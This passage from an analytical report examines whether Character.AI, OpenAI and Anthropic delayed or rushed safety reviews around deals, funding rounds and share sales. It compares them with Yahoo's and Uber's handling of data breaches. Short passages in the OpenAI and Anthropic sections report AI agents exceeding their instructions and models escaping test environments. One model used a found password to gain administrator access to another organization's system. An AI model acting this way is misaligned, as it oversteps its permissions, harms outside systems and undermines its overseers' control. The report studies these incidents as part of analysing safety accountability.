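However, the October 2024 changes don't fit the lawsuit explanation perfectly. A company can't design and test new filters in a day, so Character.AI must have started before Garcia filed. It may have learned that her family was preparing to sue, or it may have begun in August, once the deal was done. The dates alone don't show which. Pressure from lawsuits could explain why the company eventually made the changes but not why it hadn't made them sooner.

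The hold-up problem is a poor commercial explanation for waiting in this case, because Google was buying a licence and hiring researchers, not taking over the app that needed the protections. The founders' expected departure is a more plausible reason. But Shazeer says he wanted the company to continue because millions of people loved the product, and there is no public evidence that his plans to leave slowed its safety work.

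### The bankruptcy sale

Character.AI is now going through another deal. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that Disney had moved to hire most of the employees the month before, while letting them keep the app running during the sale. Disney also agreed to pay $20 million for a licence. As with Google two years earlier, a large company is taking the technology and staff and leaving the app to someone else. Anand had already left to become Disney's chief technology officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

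Character.AI is selling its app to Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, for $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

This time, state attorneys general intervened before closing. Forty of them filed a notice in October, described in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They pointed out that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could undo them. By November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says the sale covers chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1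 million of them registered to minors.

The states also say the purchase contract doesn't require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or data deletion requests after the sale closes, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). They want the judge to exclude the most sensitive data from the sale and write user protections into the order approving it. The hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to close the sale around 31 December. Unless the order or a settlement with the states makes the 2025 ban binding, the new owner could let teenagers back into open-ended chat wherever the law allows it.

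## Did OpenAI's partnerships and funding rounds delay its safety reviews?

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. In 2024, OpenAI shortened the safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, to about a week. OpenAI relied on outside money throughout this period, but no one is on record blaming an unfinished deal in either case, and launch dates better explain the shortened tests. In 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI held back products and paused training because of safety concerns.

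### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft described its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the process in 2021 for models above an agreed level of capability. The board is supposed to review each of these models before its first release or its use in another product. Staff from both companies prepare documents on the risks they looked for, how they measured them and what they did about them. The paper gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that went through the process.

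Some people had used GPT-4 before that review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made this public in June 2024, when he told Roose (2024), a New York Times reporter, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of the Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, and Kokotajlo had heard that the safety board hadn't approved the test.

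Microsoft first denied that the test used any OpenAI model, but confirmed Kokotajlo's account after the article appeared. Bing had run "a small flight", a limited trial on live users, that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

The trial probably took place while Microsoft was negotiating its next investment in OpenAI. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points to a public support thread in which a Bing user complained about the chatbot's strange behaviour on 23 November 2022. Two months later, Microsoft announced an investment of about $10 billion, and a deal of that size usually takes months to settle. But the complaint may not have concerned GPT-4, because Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020.

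An overlap would be weak evidence because Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was continuous. According to Entrepreneur India's *Why Did Microsoft Ditch OpenAI's Board Observer Seat?*, Microsoft had already invested in 2019 and 2021.

Microsoft ran the trial, so it was Microsoft's job to bring it to the board first, but OpenAI shares responsibility for what happened next. Kokotajlo said that the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. OpenAI does seem to have objected in some form. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on its unreleased model into Bing.

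OpenAI's directors knew less than the joint safety board did. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman, the chief executive, never told them about the trial in India. In the winter of 2022 he told them that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

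The missing review may have mattered. Fortune (2023) recounts that when Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, the chatbot wrote that it loved Roose and wanted to escape its role as a search engine. Willison found the November complaint very similar to the conversations that caused this bad press, and suspects that nobody on the relevant Microsoft teams had seen it. A review before the trial could have required someone to collect and read such complaints.

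This is the clearest case of deferral in OpenAI's history. The companies' own rule required a review, but the product went ahead without one and the review came later. It is much less clear that the investment talks played any part. A company hoping for $10 billion has a reason not to complain when its investor skips a step, but OpenAI's reported warning suggests that it was willing to. The hold-up problem doesn't fit either, since the investor, not the developer, skipped the review, apparently because it wanted to try out a product.

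### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission in order to make money. Several former executives and directors testified under oath at the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk owns a competing AI developer and his lawyers were trying to discredit Altman, so their questions don't give a balanced picture of OpenAI's reviews.

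Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

She was probably talking about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that came out in November 2023. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* reports that Tasha McCauley, a former director, accused Altman of misleading others about whether that model needed an internal review before launch. Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI released it without any review. If this is right, it is worse than the trial in India in one respect, because OpenAI's chief executive would have given a false reason for skipping the board. But the reported testimony doesn't connect the decision to a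 deal.

Murati's job shows how a deal could have influenced safety decisions. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports that she oversaw the safety teams while leading the partnership with Microsoft, and helped negotiate three agreements with the company. An executive in that position would have to raise a missed review with the people she was negotiating with. Her main complaint at the trial, however, was that Altman told different people opposite things, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

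Toner came closest to blaming investors, testifying that Altman's relationships with them had worsened the problems that led the board to dismiss him in November 2023. Those problems were mostly about honesty, though, and Toner said ChatGPT's safety was not the board's main worry. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, former directors gave his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight as their reasons for dismissing him. Shivon Zilis, another former director, described "extreme concern" on the board over ChatGPT's release, but her complaint was that nobody had told the board about it.

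Toner also said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The review that Microsoft skipped in 2022 might therefore not have caught much.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified on 7 May that the company became more focused on products while she worked there. Piedmont Exedra reports that she left after learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of human-level AI and how to reduce them. If nobody took over the team's work, OpenAI cancelled it rather than deferred it.

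Campbell and Altman disagreed about whether safety work needs large deals. Under cross-examination, she accepted that OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing power to build commercial products, but said its mission didn't necessarily require that power. Altman argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Both could be partly right. Testing the most capable models requires having them, which is expensive, but the investors who provide the money expect products.

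The trial didn't settle these questions, and no court has decided whether OpenAI skipped or rushed a safety review. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* quotes the judge telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI". Musk lost because he had sued too late. As The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out, a verdict on those grounds doesn't decide whether his complaint was right. He has said he will appeal, but the appeal will probably be about when he should have known enough to sue.

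### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its preparedness framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Testers compressed the work into one week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Fortune (2024) reports nine days. According to Windows Central, sources told the Post that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests.

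OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its safety staff but denied cutting corners. An unnamed member of the preparedness team, quoted by The Decoder, said the team had done all the tests on a compressed schedule. The team member called this "just not the best way to do it" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

If the team did finish every test before the launch, OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety review rather than deferring it. The rush could still have made the tests less thorough. Testers with one week have little time to follow up a strange result, and managers who have already invited people to a party will find it awkward to cancel the launch. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass anyway, so the rush may not have changed the result. OpenAI also held back the model's voice feature for months while it ran more safety tests.

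The best evidence of a motive is a former employee's description of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet product shipping dates. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, quoted the former employee in a letter to Altman that August. They asked whether OpenAI had changed its review process since the trial in India and the launch of GPT-4o, and under what circumstances a product could bypass review.

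In April 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models. Windows Central reported that testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and quoted a source who said the company was not making public safety a priority. OpenAI replied that it had tested its models and reduced the catastrophic risks.

The report came shortly after OpenAI had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, at the time the largest funding round by any AI company. The timing doesn't show that the two were connected, because the practice could have begun well before it was reported. OpenAI had already cut the tests of GPT-4o to about a week nearly a year earlier. A shorter schedule may also be reasonable if software can now run tests that used to take people weeks. Whether it was reasonable for these models depends on which tests OpenAI dropped.

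### A deal, a launch date or a rival?

GPT-4 is a useful comparison because testers examined it while OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft. It was released in March 2023, so its six months of testing would have begun around September 2022 and continued through the announcement of the $10 billion investment in January. If open deals shortened OpenAI's tests, GPT-4's should have been among the shortest, but they lasted far longer than GPT-4o's. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 was a big step up from earlier models and probably needed more testing, and because some users in India got an early version without any review.

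Launch dates explain the evidence about GPT-4o better than partnerships or funding rounds do. The party invitations, the compressed week of testing and the former employee's remark about shipping dates all suggest that OpenAI chose a date first and scheduled the tests to fit it. Competition may have influenced the date, since OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Kokotajlo also described OpenAI as racing to be the first to build human-level AI.

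Partnerships could still be part of the explanation. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's technology for Bing, which competes with Google's search engine, and investors who value a company at $300 billion expect it to keep releasing products. This pressure continues after a contract is signed and may well increase. A partner can rush a product to market and cut its tests short even if no one decided to postpone them until a deal was signed.

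| Episode | Timing | Knowledge | Motive | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing trial in India, 2022 | Probably during investment talks | Strong: the companies' own rule required a review | None public | Against a deal effect: testers had up to six months for GPT-4 in the same period |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | No deal mentioned in reported testimony | Strong, if Murati is right | Alleged false claim of legal clearance | None |
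| GPT-4o tests, May 2024 | Weak: the Microsoft partnership was continuous | Strong: employees complained at the time | Shipping dates, according to a former employee | Far less time than GPT-4 |
| Tests lasting days, reported April 2025 | Weak: the report followed a funding round | Moderate: unnamed sources objected | None that mentions a deal | Far less time than GPT-4 |

New evidence could change the GPT-4 Turbo row the most. Murati's statement is sworn and specific, and OpenAI's lawyers would know whether they had cleared the model. A message from autumn 2023 explaining why the model had to launch without a review would be evidence of motive, which the other cases lack.

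### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model work and slowed the release of a new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company could not rule out that Astra's cybersecurity capabilities had reached "critical", the most serious risk level in its preparedness framework. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' capabilities were getting ahead of its safety work.

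OpenAI slowed down while it was preparing for a share sale. Its closest rival, Anthropic, was also preparing for one but did not slow down, saying that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

The hold on Astra was short. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 4 September Microsoft was selling the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to businesses through its Foundry platform. A few weeks may have been enough to add the missing safeguards. But OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework that defines "critical", because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical. It is hard to tell from the outside whether Astra became safer in those weeks or OpenAI changed its requirements.

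OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes the company as saying that training would resume only once it was confident it had more safeguards. The following week, on 28 September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this version was more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of unauthorized behaviour.

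These decisions were the opposite of deferring safety work. In 2026, OpenAI based the timing of a model's release on test results and paused training until the safeguards were ready, whereas in 2024 it had fitted its tests around a launch date. The company also gave safety as its reason, which is more direct evidence of motive than exists for any of the earlier episodes.

That evidence comes from OpenAI itself, though, and companies are more willing to disclose a pause than a shortcut. OpenAI was also under a lot of pressure. In July, its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. The company announced the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives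 were due to meet President Trump in Washington. The safety concerns may still have been real, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have paused if nothing had gone wrong in public. Outsiders may be better able to check such claims in future, since Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access to OpenAI's models as its employees have.

The planned share sale could even have encouraged the pauses, because investors doing due diligence would ask about recent break-ins. There is no direct evidence that this influenced OpenAI.

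Altman said that safety had delayed the share sale itself. On 12 September, he told Fortune that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares that year, and that with "everything happening with safety" going public then would be ill-advised. An analysis carried by Hindustan Times treats the remark partly as a dig at Anthropic, which was expected to list soon. It also notes that OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Safety concerns may therefore have delayed the listing little or not at all.

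## Did Anthropic postpone safety work until its funding and share sale were complete?

The public evidence mostly suggests that Anthropic's caution did not depend on whether it needed investors' money, although the timing of two decisions makes it look that way. Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February 2026, and twelve days later it dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. This weakened a promise but did not postpone any work that was due. The company listed its shares on 19 November, and eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training its next model. It had disclosed a training delay to investors before selling them the shares.

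### The promise to pause

Since September 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. The original rules required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters for dangerous requests and tighter security for model weights. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous ability.

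Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans go into a published roadmap. Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes these plans as public goals on which the company will grade itself, not hard commitments.

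The gap between the two lists is widest for the most capable models, such as one that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful governments could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. It says it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

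Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that case, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a close race is the normal situation.

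### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the company says, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

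The company also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Meanwhile governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. A report by the research organization RAND, which Anthropic cites, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

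The strength of this argument depends largely on what a pause by one company would achieve. It might only change who leads if rivals are close behind, but it could slow everyone if it persuaded governments that the danger was real. A promise to pause also matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic gave this one up before that point. The company says that changing it early was more honest than defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply.

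None of this amounts to deferral, which would have required Anthropic to go ahead with a model that lacked safeguards it had already judged necessary. There is no evidence that it had done so in February. It had activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and it said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. The change reduced Anthropic's future commitments but did not delay any that were already due.

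The new policy could make a later deferral easier to detect, because Anthropic must now publish risk reports every three to six months that address gaps between its own measures and those it recommends for the industry. A report that disclosed a gap would be good evidence that the company knew about it. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and the independent trust that helps elect the board must approve the report.

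The funding round is a poor explanation for the change. Most investors would probably welcome a weaker promise to stop training, so Anthropic would have had little reason to wait for their money before announcing one. Staff had also been arguing for the new approach for about a year.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

On the day Anthropic published the new policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to remove limits on how the military could use Claude, or the company would lose a $200 million contract and go on what amounted to a government blacklist. Duffy and Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that it was unclear whether the policy change was related to the ultimatum. In its announcement, Anthropic blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" but did not mention the Pentagon.

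Anthropic probably didn't write the policy in response to that day's meeting, since the policy is detailed and the board has to approve changes. The wider dispute could still have influenced it. The blacklist was a more serious threat than losing the contract, which was worth less than 1% of what the company had just raised.

Whatever the reason for the new policy, Anthropic did not give the Pentagon what it asked for. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to allow two uses:

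- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.
- **Fully autonomous weapons**, which choose and attack targets without a human. He said current AI is not reliable enough for this and offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more so, which the Pentagon had not accepted.

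The Pentagon wanted contractors to accept any lawful use. According to Amodei, it threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the limits. He answered that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either use. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether the company or the government gets to decide. The talks failed, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

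Anthropic refused an open demand to drop safeguards and lost the customer. This is some evidence that it will put a safeguard ahead of a deal, although a limit in a contract is easier to keep than a promise to stop training. No such demand is known from Character.AI's deal with Google or from OpenAI's funding rounds.

### Caution before the share sale

Anthropic had delayed a release for safety testing during an earlier funding round. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told them to take the time they needed to test the model. After almost a week they concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released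 it slightly late.

A delay of a few days does a company little competitive harm, but Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. The company was also preparing to file for its listing during those months.

Anthropic told investors in its public prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new frontier model. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the delay lasted more than a month and was meant to strengthen protection against theft of the company's model weights and intellectual property. The listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record.

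Amodei then announced in his essay of 30 November that pretraining of the next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

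### One delay or two?

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| What moved | Pretraining of a new frontier base model | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Dates | "Recently" decided | From November to January |
| Purpose | Protecting weights and intellectual property | Protecting weights and improving alignment |

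These are probably the same delay. By late October, Anthropic could already have known that a run planned for November would start more than a month late, in December or January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, also treats them as one delay.

The match isn't certain, though. The essay adds a second purpose, alignment (training a model to behave as people intend). The prospectus could also refer to an earlier postponement that was due to end in November, in which case the move to January was a further delay. Anthropic does not appear to have said which is right.

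If Anthropic delayed training only once, it decided to do so before the share sale and told investors about it, so it did not wait for their money before acting cautiously. If it delayed training twice, it may have decided on the second delay after the listing, but it had already accepted the first while the sale was pending. In either case, it held up training until it had better safeguards rather than postponing safety work.

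Before the listing, the prospectus listed the delay as a risk that could cost shareholders money. Afterwards, Amodei presented it as an example for the industry to follow. The timing may have been deliberate, but companies also usually limit what they publish outside the prospectus while selling shares.

### Did any of the safety work itself wait?

The stronger suspicion is that Anthropic delayed moving staff to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days before the listing. It would be deferral if managers had decided in October that they needed the second group on safety but kept them on products until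 the shares were sold. There is no public evidence that they did this.

Anthropic knew that its security needed work. Its February roadmap included research projects on information security, and by the end of November it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. To show that Anthropic deferred any of this work, one would need evidence that managers had set a date for it and then pushed the date back.

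A shortage of money can't explain a delay at Anthropic. According to the newsletter thezvi, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, almost five months before the listing.

Another disclosure in the prospectus is closer to deferral. Anthropic suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests after four of its AI models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system. If Anthropic released a model during the suspension that would normally have gone through those tests, it postponed safety work. But it would have done so because of the accident, not the share sale, and continuing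 with unsafe tests could have done more harm.

### Can outsiders check the schedule?

Tech Trenches points out that people outside Anthropic never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough. Amodei said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, but outsiders have no agreed standard for judging that decision.

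The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities work. The company has not promised to publish a record of which projects used a new model during those two weeks.

The prospectus offers a partial check because a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties. OpenAI, which decided not to list its shares in 2026, gave no comparable account of its own training pause. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something. But even if training slipped by "more than a month", the run might not have been ready on time anyway. Outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, which has had access to Anthropic's internal data, could in principle compare the dates with Anthropic's internal plans.

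The market's reaction doesn't help much either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently weren't alarmed by a six-week delay, but some funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

### What caution costs Anthropic

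Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Such a company has to keep releasing models, and a safeguard that delays a release by six weeks takes up a good part of the period when that model earns the most.

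Computing contracts add to the pressure. By the end of September Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Much of this is due whether or not the company uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the SpaceX agreements alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. Six weeks at that rate comes to about $4.3 billion. Anthropic wouldn't lose the whole amount during a training delay, because it can use the chips to serve customers or run other research, but it would have to keep paying while it waited for revenue from the delayed model.

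Anthropic also told investors that it competes for computing power with companies that have far more money, many of which build rival models. It said it could fall behind if it failed to get enough computing power or divided it badly between its own projects. Safety research draws on the same limited supply as the company's other work.

As at OpenAI, this pressure continues after a deal closes. After the listing, Anthropic still had contracts to fulfil and rivals to compete with, and it also had public shareholders who watch quarterly results. Anthropic conceded in the prospectus that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

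The prospectus also contains less about slowing down than Amodei's essays do. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and said that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay announced on 30 November seems inconsistent with that, since Anthropic did not make it conditional on what its rivals did. If that reading is right, the company was more willing to slow down alone than it told investors.

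### How much computing goes to safety

Anthropic has published one figure for how it divides its resources. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called the figure conservative because it counted computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

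EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the sample week was 13 to 20 July, after the confidential filing and four months before the listing. A single week can't show whether safety work had slowed for the sale. That would require the same measure from before the company began preparing to list and from after 19 November. A sharp rise in December would support the suspicion that safety work had been postponed, but the training delay could also cause a rise by freeing chips for other research.

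Computing is a rough measure of effort, so using 6% of it for safety doesn't mean that only 6% of the company's effort goes to safety. Fixing 18,000 security issues takes a lot of engineers' time and perhaps not many chips, while a single large training run uses an enormous number of chips.

### When a partner reports a problem

Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, sells access to its models and supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Even so, Amazon told the US government about a weakness in the safeguards of one of Anthropic's models, and the weakness was then fixed.

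A partner with this much at stake has reasons to keep quiet, because a safety problem could lower the value of the shares it holds and upset a large customer. It also has reasons to act, since it sells the models to its own customers and could share the blame if a model caused harm. Amazon reported the problem despite the business relationship. Once the government knew about the weakness, either company would have found it much harder to postpone dealing with it.

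## What happened when companies held back problems during a sale or funding round?

Yahoo, Uber and the tobacco company Altria each made a deal while they had a serious problem to explain, and courts and regulators have since published much of what happened inside the companies. While selling most of its business to Verizon, Yahoo concealed a data breach from the buyer. Uber hid a breach for a year and told an investor, SoftBank, before it told the public. Altria told a regulator that it was worried about teenagers vaping, then bought a third of Juul, the leading e-cigarette maker. Yahoo and Uber began hiding their breaches long before they agreed to the deals, and the evidence suggests they did so for other reasons, though the deals had more effect on who found out and when.

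### Yahoo and Verizon

In late 2014 Yahoo's security team discovered that hackers associated with Russia had broken into its systems. By December the team had concluded that the hackers had copied the personal data of at least 108 million users, and probably the entire user database. The stolen files included phone numbers, dates of birth, scrambled passwords, and security questions and answers. Within days the head of security reported the theft to senior managers and lawyers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made these findings in an order that Altaba (2018) made public when it settled the case. Yahoo took the name Altaba after the sale.

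Yahoo warned 26 users whose email accounts hackers had entered because of the users' connections to Russia. It did not warn the other users or tell its auditors or outside lawyers. In its reports to shareholders, it continued to describe a breach as something that might happen. Yahoo later admitted that its lawyers had known enough in 2014 to justify a much closer investigation but had not pursued one.

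In the summer of 2016 Yahoo was negotiating to sell its operating business to Verizon. By June a new head of security had concluded that hackers had probably stolen Yahoo's whole database over several intrusions, and that it could appear for sale online very soon. At least one senior manager heard this during the negotiations.

During due diligence, Verizon asked Yahoo about past breaches. Yahoo sent a spreadsheet listing four minor ones and falsely claimed to know of no others. Verizon requested a call about those four, and on that call, on 27 June, Yahoo again left out the 2014 theft. On 23 July the companies signed a $4.8 billion purchase agreement, in which Yahoo stated that, to its knowledge, there had been no breach likely to seriously harm the business.

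On 22 September 2016, Yahoo told Verizon and the public about the theft, which it said affected 500 million accounts. The SEC did not say what prompted the announcement. Because the sale had not closed, Verizon could still renegotiate, and in February 2017 the two companies cut the price by $350 million, or 7.25%. Verizon completed the purchase that June.

About 21 months passed between December 2014 and the announcement. For roughly the first 18, Yahoo was not yet in the talks that the SEC describes, so the sale to Verizon can explain only about the last three months of delay. The earlier delay looks like neglect. The SEC found that Yahoo had acted negligently and had no proper procedure for deciding what to disclose when its security team reported a theft.

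Yahoo's silence during the sale is harder to excuse, because the company gave a false answer to a direct question. No one at Yahoo is on public record as saying the reason was to protect the price, though that is an obvious motive. The employee who filled in the spreadsheet may not have known about the 2014 theft, but at least one senior manager did.

Altaba paid the SEC a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in* describes the case as the SEC's first against a public company over breach notification. It also reports that Yahoo had agreed to pay $80 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

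The price cut is much larger than either payment, but most of it isn't a cost of secrecy, since Verizon would presumably have offered less if Yahoo had told it in June. Suppose telling Verizon and the public then would have cost Yahoo the same $350 million but spared it the other $115 million. Silence would have cost nothing if the breach never came out, and $465 million if it did. A seller that cared only about money would have kept quiet if it thought the chance of exposure was below about 75%. Much of the $115 million was for the earlier silence, and Yahoo might have owed it anyway, so the financial deterrent to silence was even weaker. But this leaves out lawsuits by users and the risk that Verizon would walk away. Verizon was also about to take over the database and probably the security team's records, so a seller in Yahoo's position had little reason to expect the secret to last.

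### Uber and SoftBank

When hackers broke into Uber in 2016, the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at the ride-hailing company. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the FTC about the company's data security on 4 November. Ten days later the hackers emailed him to say they had stolen a large amount of user data, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. His staff soon confirmed the theft, which included records on about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

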